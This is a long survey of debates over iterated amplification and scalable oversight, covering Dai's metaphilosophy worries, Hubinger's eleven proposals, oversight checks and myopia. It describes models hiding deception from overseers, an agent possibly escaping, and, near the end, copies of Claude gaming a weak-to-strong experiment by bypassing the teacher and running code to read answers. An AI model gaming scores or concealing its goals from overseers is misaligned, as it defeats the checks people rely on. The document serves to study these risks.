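But copies of one person share blind spots. Suppose that every copy gives the same wrong answer on 10% of questions, and that on the rest each copy is right eight times in nine, independently of the others. Each copy is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right only 86.9% of the time, and adding more copies can't raise that above 90%. If all the mistakes come from shared blind spots, voting doesn't improve accuracy. Voting can even reduce accuracy. If each copy has only a 40% chance of getting a question right, a majority of three has a 35% chance and a majority of 21 has a 17% chance.

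Besides voting, one copy in HCH can look for objections to another's answer, and may notice a flaw because it is new to the argument. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued similarly that a single person can use explicit reasoning to notice when their intuition is unreliable. He added that explicit reasoning has worked well in surroundings very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but said that both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe, and that one sometimes overrules the other. He suggested that human manipulators had already got past both in Nazism and cults, and he expected the check to fail more often against a powerful AI.

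Christiano's defence against attacks is to keep each piece too simple to contain one, and it isn't aimed at Dai's first problem either. Someone can think carefully about the creatures in the game and reach the wrong answer while being sane and cooperative. Other copies of that person may find the answer convincing for the same reasons.

### Whose mistakes matter

Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs. He thought it much harder to deliberate well than to manipulate someone's values, and he supported work on the problem, though he thought he could contribute more to intent alignment. His most useful reply was to distinguish two roles that humans play in his scheme. They help train the AI to reason corrigibly, and later they are the users it helps. The scheme has to cope with human failures in training, or it won't produce an aligned AI. Christiano proposed to train the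 people who do this work and to use them in ways that tolerate their remaining faults. Users' failures need other remedies, because a well-trained supervisor can't replace the person whose wishes the AI is trying to serve.

This surprised Dai, because Christiano's argument for a basin of corrigibility had mentioned only one human, who trained the AI, corrected it and supplied its preferences. Christiano said he usually pictured the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to google.com. The engineer trains a system to answer questions, including what an agent should do to be corrigible to a particular customer. Dai doubted that "corrigible" was still the right word, since Google would be unlikely to let a customer modify its AI or switch it off, and thought "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" was closer.

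Zhu had already said that the scheme doesn't aim to correct most of the user's failings, since the assistants are meant to help people with philosophy rather than do it for them. For example, a team of 1,000 competent people could make substantial progress on metaphilosophy in ten years, and an AI assistant might provide similar benefits faster and more cheaply. Zhu admits that philosophically incompetent humans could still run the world and waste most of its potential. He calls this an extremely important but separate question, and thinks such a world would still be better than extinction.

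Zhu also discusses accidental persuasion, in which an assistant might lead its user to a terrible conclusion while thinking only in ways the user approves of. In the FAQ's example, the user becomes a suicide bomber. Zhu calls this potentially severe but not fatal to the scheme, because a brilliant human assistant could have the same effect. He adds that some people may have passed a threshold of rationality beyond which long thought, free from adversarial pressure, leads them only to correct beliefs.

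That is a fair answer about users, since no one expects a tool to make its owner wise. It is weaker for the overseer, because training spreads the overseer's judgment through the whole system. In the overseer's case, the threshold of rationality has to exist and the overseer has to be above it.

Dai suggested relying on an idealised person instead. The AI's final goal would refer to the considered views of simulated people living in a safe and familiar virtual environment. It would learn from real people only as a means to that goal, so a sufficiently powerful AI could stop relying on them if they became corrupted. Shah objected that sheltered people miss experiences that matter. The writer Christopher Hitchens, for example, thought waterboarding was acceptable until he underwent it. Christiano answered that idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views.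 Shah then withdrew the objection, but the idealised people would still have to do the philosophy.

### Why philosophy is hard to copy

To protect people from persuasive mistakes, an AI would need to know what makes a philosophical argument good. Metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what counts as progress in it, is meant to supply that knowledge. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions when they have no established method for answering them. Philosophy may be able to solve any kind of problem, but it is very slow. Someone who spends a lifetime on a philosophical question is unlikely to become justifiably confident in an answer, and some questions remain unsettled after thousands of years of work.

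Seen from outside, philosophy looks like an interminable debate, in which every argument meets a counterargument and every counterargument a reply. In mathematics, a proof can end the debate, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing mistakes. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. They arrange harder problems above NP in levels, called the polynomial hierarchy. "There is a proof *x* that passes the check" involves one move. "There is a plan *x* such that for every objection *y* there is a good reply *z*" involves three, so it belongs to a higher level. Dai suspected that no fixed number of rounds would settle all philosophical questions, and worried that several approaches to alignment would mainly speed up the subjects that need few rounds.

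Dai also compares philosophy to an imaginary computer that can revise what it has printed. The computer solves a problem if it eventually prints the right answer and never changes it, but no one watching can tell whether the current answer is final. Likewise, if an HCH stopped after a million years of thought, nobody could tell whether one more round of argument would overturn its conclusion.

If people can't work out how such a machine operates, they might train an AI to imitate it. To show what could go wrong, Dai breaks philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in light of what one learns. An AI might learn to evaluate arguments, and a search could then find the ones it rates highest. But there are too few examples to teach an AI how people come up with new arguments, and the changes in people's thinking are hidden.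 Dai could not see how anyone could be confident of avoiding disaster with evaluation alone.

HCH has an advantage here because it copies a whole person, who can do all three. But each copy starts from the same state of mind, so what one copy learns can affect the others only if it fits in a message. Saunders's low-bandwidth overseer, who sees only a few words at a time, would find this especially hard. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders concludes that people would have to understand metaphilosophy well enough to write it out explicitly before starting the scheme, because the lookup table that could replace this overseer would have no philosophical intuition.

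Saunders's example is decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Researchers would need to design an algorithm, perhaps one far too large to run directly, that produced criteria for a good decision theory, a range of candidates and a starting probability for each. Saunders counts it in the scheme's favour that this might be easier than finding the right theory themselves. A high-bandwidth overseer could instead read a summary of a decision and judge it well enough without any explicit theory, at least if strange cases rarely came up. But that overseer could also read a whole argument that was persuasive but wrong, and might be misled by it.

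### The argument from philosophical difficulty

The wider worry is that a good long-term future depends on many philosophical questions that people find hard to answer. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, lists five ways things could still go well, and thinks that human safety problems, competition and poor coordination make it hard to reach any of them without something going wrong. Dai's writings from the same period suggest the main obstacle to each:

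| How things could go well | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| People solve the important philosophical problems first and give AI the answers | Some problems have stayed open for thousands of years |
| People solve metaphilosophy and program an AI to do philosophy | Nobody understands philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning |
| AI learns philosophy from humans or uses simulations of them | Important parts of the reasoning are hidden or leave too little data |
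| Everyone halts technology after AI but before space colonisation, and reflects for thousands or millions of years | Competing groups would all have to stop |
| AIs are corrigible to their users, and enough users care about getting philosophy right | AI may corrupt users' values before they find the answers |

Iterated amplification relies on learning from humans and on corrigible AI. Shah was most optimistic about corrigibility. In the discussion below Dai's post, he argued that overseers who care about philosophy will worry about their values drifting, and that a corrigible AI would then take care not to corrupt them. If some questions were dangerous even to ask, the AI could hold them back until it and the overseer had a theory of how values become corrupted. They could also work on metaphilosophy together, which should be easier than doing so now without such an AI.

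Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it when AI reaches human level, AI may not be much help with it, and will be speeding up technology in the meantime. Any damage to people's values before they find a remedy might be permanent. It is also unclear whether an AI can wait, because one that holds back every risky question may be unable to act, and users can turn to a competitor that takes more risks.

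Shah pointed out that technology already moves faster than philosophy, so Dai needed to show that AI would widen the gap faster than it would have grown anyway. Shah thought AI might even narrow it, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and so have more room to improve, and because the internet holds plenty of philosophical writing for AI to learn from. Dai guessed that there was at least ten times as much scientific and engineering writing. More importantly, Dai argued, experiments show when a technical idea is wrong, so developers can push AI much harder in technical subjects without it going wrong. Dai added that companies also have more reason to pay for technical ability.

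Shah accepted this for AI that works on a subject directly, but in iterated amplification, progress in every subject has to pass through human reasoning. Shah therefore took the lack of data as a reason to be pessimistic about solving metaphilosophy, but not as a reason to expect technology to gain more than philosophy. This is a good reply to the claim about relative speed, but it gives little reason for optimism about philosophy. Shah admitted to having no good arguments for that optimism and removed it from the newsletter.

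Part of Dai's forecast has held up. By July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, AI had proved new theorems in mathematics, where checking is unusually reliable. It is harder to say how far philosophy has fallen behind, because philosophy has no comparable test.

Saunders asked whether rough philosophical answers might be enough for a pretty good future, even if the best possible one requires much more. Dai saw a significant chance that they would be but thought it unwise to rely on luck. Saunders would have called a future of happy human descendants pretty good, while Dai thought more might be at stake, including possible ways to influence universes larger or richer than this one. Saunders eventually agreed that philosophy deserved more effort because a great deal of value might be lost, but not that a good future was impossible without it.

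A commenter called Shmi supported the case for rough answers with an example from physics. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, makes very precise predictions despite unresolved mathematical problems in its foundations. But physicists know the theory works because they can test its predictions, and Dai's main complaint about philosophy is that it has no such tests.

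Others doubted that "solving metaphilosophy" means anything definite. One critic observed that Dai's description of philosophy would fit almost any thinking, including choosing a move in chess. The critic added that someone living a thousand years ago might have insisted just as confidently that the world needed progress in "metatheology". The critic wanted a definition of metaphilosophy clear enough that anyone who tried to define metatheology as clearly would notice that the idea was empty. A reply to Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) called the concept "hopelessly broad".

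Dai answers that people should come to understand philosophy at least as well as they now understand mathematics or science. That gives the project a direction but no way to tell when it has succeeded. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested improving models of philosophical reasoning until they consistently agreed with one another and with careful humans. Dai replied that they might all fail on a class of problems nobody had noticed, in which case their agreement would not show that they were right.

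### Dai's position in 2025 and 2026

*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (November 2025) describes much of this work as an attempt to make certain problems in AI risk clearer to Dai and others. Philosophical problems come first on its list. Dai hopes to reach AI researchers, company leaders, policymakers and their advisers, some of whom may be AIs. In a June 2026 interview for the research organisation Forethought, Dai and the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with questions about the long-run future. They also discussed whether a good future requires people to agree about philosophy, or only to design good institutions.

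In other recent comments, Dai says it would be enormously risky to transition to advanced AI without either solving metaphilosophy or building AIs that can reach correct philosophical conclusions by themselves. Dai argues that corrigible assistants would not be enough, because they could add arguments to a debate faster than anyone could read them, and people would be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusions too. AI might even slow philosophical progress if it is better at inventing plausible ideas and persuading people of them than at finding true ones. Dai wants to pause AI development now, partly to gain time to work on this problem.

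Dai has also noticed a reason to expect the opposite. AI might speed up philosophy and strategy much more than science, because they don't have to wait for experiments, as science often does. In 2019, philosophy had looked so difficult to Dai because it lacked experiments. That lack may make philosophical work faster without making people any better able to tell whether the results are right.

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful that AI can do good philosophy, but agrees that the greatest difficulty is that people generally can't verify the answers. One of Dai's correspondents thought it best to hand philosophy over to AI anyway, because Anthropic's Claude already reasons about it better than the people who will make the decisions. Dai replied by asking what another AI, Grok, was telling its owner, Elon Musk, about philosophy.

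Another 2026 Forethought episode discussed whether people could recognise an AI that was superhuman at philosophy, since it is hard to judge philosophy that is better than your own. Moorhouse doubted that having AIs repeatedly evaluate themselves would work well enough. Christiano's scheme is meant to solve this problem by making the judge stronger than the system it judges. But if the judge consists of copies of one person, it also inherits that person's idea of what good philosophy is.

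## How Shah and Hubinger sorted the amplification proposals

Whether Christiano's judge amounts to copies of one person depends on how the distillation step trains each new model. A model that learns to copy the amplified system should end up close to HCH, but one that learns to get its approval may end up quite different. People called both schemes iterated amplification, which made it easy to defend one with arguments that only worked for the other.

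### Copying or scoring

Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019) collects misunderstandings that Dai and others once had. Dai wrote it partly as a reminder, after reading one of Christiano's clarifications with a strong feeling of having heard it from him before.

Several entries concern the word "preferences". When Christiano says that an agent follows someone's short-term preferences, he means what the person would want to happen soon if they had thought about it for a long time. One reader compared this to AlphaZero, a program that plays chess. The move its network suggests at once is like a preference without reflection, and the move it chooses after a long search is like a preference on reflection. An agent that follows preferences on reflection can know that its user wants to be able to correct it and still resist, if it wrongly concludes that the user would feel differently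 after more thought. This weakens the off-button argument, which relies on the overseer's current wishes being easy to predict.

The entry on distillation matters most for comparing the schemes. Summaries often described distillation as supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. Dai reported that Christiano and others working on the scheme usually had reinforcement learning in mind, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever scores well. Reinforcement learning brings an outer alignment problem, because the score might reward the wrong thing. Dai thought earlier writing on the scheme had neglected to describe this problem.

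Some readers were still confused. One pointed to posts in which Christiano preferred a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. Another had wavered between three possible reasons to expect the scheme to avoid catastrophe: it starts from safe human behaviour and amplification preserves that safety, corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, or researchers will invent ways to prevent worst-case failures. This reader thought Yudkowsky had attacked the first argument and Christiano had replied with the last.

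### What Shah's newsletter added

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, started the *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018 to summarise each week's research. It had over 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's page on the newsletter. Shah summarised a work and then gave an opinion of it under a separate label, so readers could learn what a proposal was without taking on Shah's view of it.

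In *Alignment Newsletter #13* (July 2018), Shah recommended Zhu's FAQ but declined to summarise it because it was long and covered so much. The same issue summarises an argument by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, that strong optimisation makes rare events matter. If someone draws a million numbers from a normal distribution and keeps the largest, it will almost certainly be at least four standard deviations above the mean, though a single draw has only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being that high. Shah thought that people keep each other in check fairly well without deeply understanding how humans work, and that this might carry over, step by step, to more capable AI, but admitted to being pretty confused about it.

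A 2019 issue explained that Ought had changed its approach. In Factored Cognition, people divide a task until they can do the pieces, whereas in Factored Evaluation they divide the job of judging an expert's work. Ought's experts could read a Wikipedia article that the judge couldn't see, though the judge could check whether a quotation came from it. Ought hoped to move on to questions such as whether the judge should have laser eye surgery.

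In the opinion that followed, Shah connected this to distillation. Factored Cognition produces answers for a model to imitate, while Factored Evaluation produces a score for reinforcement learning to maximise. Switching to Factored Evaluation makes sense if reinforcement learning works much better than imitation. But Factored Evaluation trains a model to judge tasks, so developers must also train a model to do them. If the best way to divide a task differs from the best way to divide its evaluation, Factored Cognition may have the advantage.

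Dai had wondered why anyone would give up imitation, and found the reason in an older post by Christiano. Imitation trains the wrong behaviour when the model can't match the system it imitates, and in iterated amplification that system keeps getting stronger. If the amplified system answers a question with a 20-step proof, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, the model will produce a correct proof only 12% of the time. It might do better to give a short argument for a weaker claim, but training by imitation doesn't reward that.

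Below the newsletter, Dai raised a problem specific to reinforcement learning. If the overseer's scoring has a security hole, training with enough computing power will eventually find an output that exploits it, reward that output highly and make it more common. Garrabrant's million draws show why even a hole that is very hard to hit by accident is a risk. Dai suspected that such exploits had been avoidable in practice only because training had used limited computing power.

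Christiano replied that developers need to fix these weaknesses anyway, since a competitive AI has to search for highly rated actions when people use it, not only during training. Dai thought the overseer's own search was likely to be safer, because the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many options to consider, whereas the training process searches blindly within limits its designers set beforehand. Christiano mostly hoped to solve the problem by making the overseer harder to attack. He had already acknowledged that this removes only the weaknesses that come from the human, not those the learning process adds.

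### Hubinger's four tests

Evan Hubinger had worked with Christiano at OpenAI before joining MIRI, and set out to compare complete proposals, including the parts meant to catch a model that learns the wrong goal. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, applies four tests to each:

- Outer alignment asks whether people would like a model that really pursued the training objective.
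- Inner alignment asks whether training will produce a model that does pursue it.
- Training competitiveness asks whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could afford the training without losing that lead.
- Performance competitiveness asks whether the finished system could do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

Suppose trainers reward a cleaning robot for the amount of dust it collects. If the robot can earn the most reward by tipping the dust out and collecting it again, they have an outer alignment problem. If they reward clean floors but the robot learns to pursue shiny floors, they have an inner alignment problem.

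The tests for competitiveness rule out doing nothing, which is safe but leaves the world exposed to other people's AI. One reader doubted that there were two separate tests, since more training improves performance. Hubinger answered that performance eventually levels off under most training methods, so more training can't make up for a method whose limit is too low.

### Imitation and approval

Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the amplified system, a person helped by a model M. In imitative amplification, the next model learns to give the same answers as Amp(M). Repeating this step with unlimited data, training time and model size leads to HCH.

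This proposal therefore passes the outer alignment test if HCH is aligned, and Dai's doubts about the judgment of the person inside HCH fully apply to it. Hubinger was hopeful because the ideal tree contains only people, whose behaviour the trainers can control. The trainers might then ensure that any powerful optimisation comes from those people, not from persuasive ideas that spread through the tree by themselves. Performance also depends on HCH, so the method will fall short if hard problems need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. Hubinger expected imitation to be competitive for work such as general decision-making but not for fine motor control.

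In approval-based amplification, the next model instead learns to give answers that Amp(M) approves of. The limit of this process is a tree in which models alternate with people, and it is generally not HCH. The model at the top maximises the approval of a person who consults an older model, which maximised the approval of another person consulting a still older model, and so on. Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is aligned.

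This matters for Zhu's argument, because its assistants seek approval while its standard for good reasoning is HCH. Confidence in a tree of people doesn't automatically extend to a tree in which half the members seek the other half's approval. Hubinger notes that the limit is HCH again if the person scores each answer by how close it is to what they would have done before seeing it. But that person would also mark down good ideas they would never have had.

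Those ideas are the main attraction of approval. If people recognise good ideas more easily than they produce them, this version could outperform HCH. It could also produce many ideas that sound convincing but are worthless. Developers would soon notice if the ideas failed quickly, but if the failures took years to appear, approval would look better than imitation until then.

### Two ways to check the model

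Training on either objective is not guaranteed to produce a model that pursues it, so Hubinger pairs each with a check. Under intermittent oversight, Amp(M) inspects the model each time the trainers update the system the model learns from. Amp(M) tries to trigger bad behaviour and uses transparency tools to look inside the model. A model that became deceptive between two inspections would have time to hide its deception.

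Relaxed adversarial training makes the inspection part of the training itself. Instead of finding inputs that make the model misbehave, the overseer only has to estimate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and training lowers that estimate while it improves the imitation. Written as a quantity to minimise, with λ for the weight on safety, this is

imitation error + λ × (probability of catastrophe, as judged by Amp(M)).

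Ideally this steers the model away from deception before it begins. But training lowers the probability that the overseer assigns, which is not always the real one, so it could produce a model whose workings are merely harder to read. Zhu's FAQ raises the same problem with audits, but it is harder to solve here because the model learns directly from the audits.

Looking for deception may be too hard, so Hubinger suggests looking for a property called myopia. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and ignores the answer's consequences. Such a model should never conclude that deceiving its overseer is a good strategy. A reader asked whether a program could test for myopia or a person would have to judge it. Hubinger replied that nobody knew yet, but hoped myopia would be easier to verify than honesty.

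Another reader described how deception could spread from a new model to the previous one. The new model realises that its goals differ from the human's and decides to hide this. The human asks the previous model to help examine the new model, and while helping, the previous model realises that its own goals differ too and also decides to hide this. Hubinger agreed that this was a problem. The overseer would have to recognise a model that *would* become deceptive if it learned certain facts, which could be quite difficult. Hubinger again suggested checking for myopia.

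In the comments, Hubinger also clarified how strong the overseer is. Hubinger had written that the overseer is always at least as strong as the systems the model learns to imitate, but that the model might become stronger than those systems, for instance by finding a much more compact way to do what they do. When a reader asked whether there was a guarantee, Hubinger replied that the overseer is guaranteed to be at least as strong as the imitated systems, but not the model itself. Zhu's picture of two steps forward and one step back depends on the overseer being stronger than the model. Hubinger also considered compression necessary for competitive training, so the scheme needs some of the compression that could make a model stronger than its overseer. Even a stronger overseer might fail if deception is easier to hide than to find.

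### Adding reinforcement learning

Three more proposals use reinforcement learning to teach what imitation can't. In recursive reward modelling, a person helped by the current assistant gives feedback on behaviour, a second model learns from that feedback to predict what the person values, and the next assistant learns to maximise that prediction. An assistant trained this way can learn long-term strategies that short-term approval wouldn't reward. It may also be much harder to keep myopic, and the models in the proposal's limiting tree might compete for control of the final answer.

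Amplification with an auxiliary objective keeps imitation but also rewards M when the person it advises does well at some task. M then has to present information in a way people can use, which might make M more transparent or teach it to manipulate them. If trainers gradually increase the weight on imitation during training, the limit is again HCH.

Amplification alongside reinforcement learning trains two models. An agent learns to do the task well, while M learns to imitate Amp(M) and to tell the person everything they need to predict what the agent will do. The developers then discard the agent and deploy only M. The agent could still do harm before then, by escaping or by choosing actions that distort M's training.

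Hubinger's assessments come out as follows. Every proposal below the first uses relaxed adversarial training.

| Proposal | Outer alignment | Inner alignment | Training competitiveness | Performance competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with intermittent oversight | Depends on HCH | May have to catch deception after it starts | Models may rarely pass the check | Depends on HCH |
| Imitation with relaxed adversarial training | Depends on HCH | May prevent deception or teach concealment | Needs more oversight, but models learn to pass | Depends on HCH |
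| Approval | Hard to guarantee | Rewards fooling the human, but may yield better assistants for oversight | Judging may teach more than copying | New ideas, or convincing bad ones |
| Recursive reward modelling | Very uncertain | Myopia is harder to check | Needs feedback, not demonstrations | Long-term strategies, but possible power struggles |
| Imitation with an auxiliary objective | HCH if imitation gets the final weight | May inform people or trick them | Richer signal, but the task costs more to run | HCH if imitation gets the final weight |
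| Imitation alongside an agent | HCH if it can predict the agent | Two models to oversee | Few limits on the agent, but M must keep up | HCH if it can predict the agent |

The proposals that are easiest to analyse are also the most closely tied to what people can already do. Moving away from imitation may lead to more capable systems, but it is then no longer clear what training will produce.

### Shah's and Ngo's responses

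Shah reduced seven of the eleven proposals (the six in the table plus debate) to one pattern. Each combines a recursive technique for outer alignment with a technique for robustness, either transparency tools or one of the two checks. Shah was glad to have the overview because no single article had previously given the full picture of even one proposal.

But Shah didn't usually think of outer alignment as a question about the best possible behaviour under an objective. The best way to minimise almost any real-world measure of error is arguably to tamper with the measurement so that it always reads zero. By that standard almost every objective would fail, including ones that would work well with the limited optimisation of real training. The hopeful entries in the table also depend on ideal conditions, because reaching HCH would take unlimited data and model size, which no developer has.

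Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, was a little confused about why Hubinger chose these eleven, since anyone could generate many more by recombining the parts. Ngo proposed six scales for comparing them, including how much each depends on human supervision, on interpreting a model's internals, and on AIs competing with one another. Imitation ranks highest on the first scale because the supervisor has to find a good action at every step. Approval only requires the supervisor to recognise a good action, and ordinary reinforcement learning only requires them to recognise a good outcome. Hubinger had told another reader that many of the missing proposals were combinations that wouldn't add much if covered separately.

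### What Christiano corrected in Nguyen's explainer

Later in 2020, Chi Nguyen published a long explainer of Christiano's agenda. Nguyen had no background in machine learning and wrote it in about four weeks during a research fellowship the previous summer. Christiano reviewed between a third and a half of it, and Nguyen left his comments in the text next to the passages they corrected. Shah found this more useful than a clean version would have been, because it showed which misunderstandings were likely.

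Nguyen had written that the scheme tries to prevent catastrophic mistakes, but Christiano said that it tries to prevent only intentional catastrophic actions. Nguyen had also described a single AI that keeps improving itself until it is the strongest possible, which might take anywhere from seconds to millennia. Christiano instead imagined developers using the method whenever they trained a system by deep learning. The rounds would run in parallel with normal training and take no longer, and the result would be about as capable as anything else the developers could have made with the same resources.

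Nguyen reported that Christiano thought a corrigible AI must also be intent-aligned. Christiano answered that he didn't really think this was true, "though I may well have said it". A reader asked how an AI could have one property without the other. One reply described someone who wants an assistant to act on its own best guesses, and may even prefer it not to accept correction so that other people can predict what it will do. An assistant that respects this wish is intent-aligned but not corrigible.

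### Weak supervisors and strong models in 2026

Researchers now usually discuss these methods under the name scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models that outperform their supervisors. Some think the induction is already working. One commenter argued that Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, was aligned well enough to serve as the base case, and that each model can help align a slightly smarter one. The commenter cited an experiment in which non-experts, helped by AI, supervised a stronger misaligned model. The experiment supports a single step of the induction, but not the claim that nothing goes wrong over many steps.

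Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on supervision by a weaker model. A weak model trains a strong one by demonstrating what it takes to be good answers, and the researchers measure how much of the strong model's potential survives:

performance gap recovered = (strong model's score after weak training − weak model's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score).

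For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a result of 0.23 means the strong model scores about 65%. Two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings and working for a total of 800 hours, then reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The copies' best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The company thought this might be because the trial was an early one that used a simple scoring method and tested only one idea.

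The experiment reverses Christiano's arrangement by making the supervisor weaker than the student, so it bears on what would happen if a model became more capable than its overseer, as Hubinger thought possible. The high score shows that a strong model can learn a lot from a teacher that often gets things wrong. It provides less evidence about deception, because the student was a small model with 4 billion parameters and the researchers measured its performance without looking for hidden goals.

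The copies of Claude also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another was supposed to predict whether some code was correct, but it ran the code and read off the result. Dai had expected this kind of exploit from a strong search against an imperfect score. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they had chosen a problem with one objective measure of success, and Anthropic acknowledges that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

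Shah, who now works at Google DeepMind, compares using AI for alignment research to hiring people, including people more competent than their employer. One risk Shah lists in *rohinmshah's shortform* is that a recruit's work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it. Shah considers such risks more severe when the recruit is an AI.
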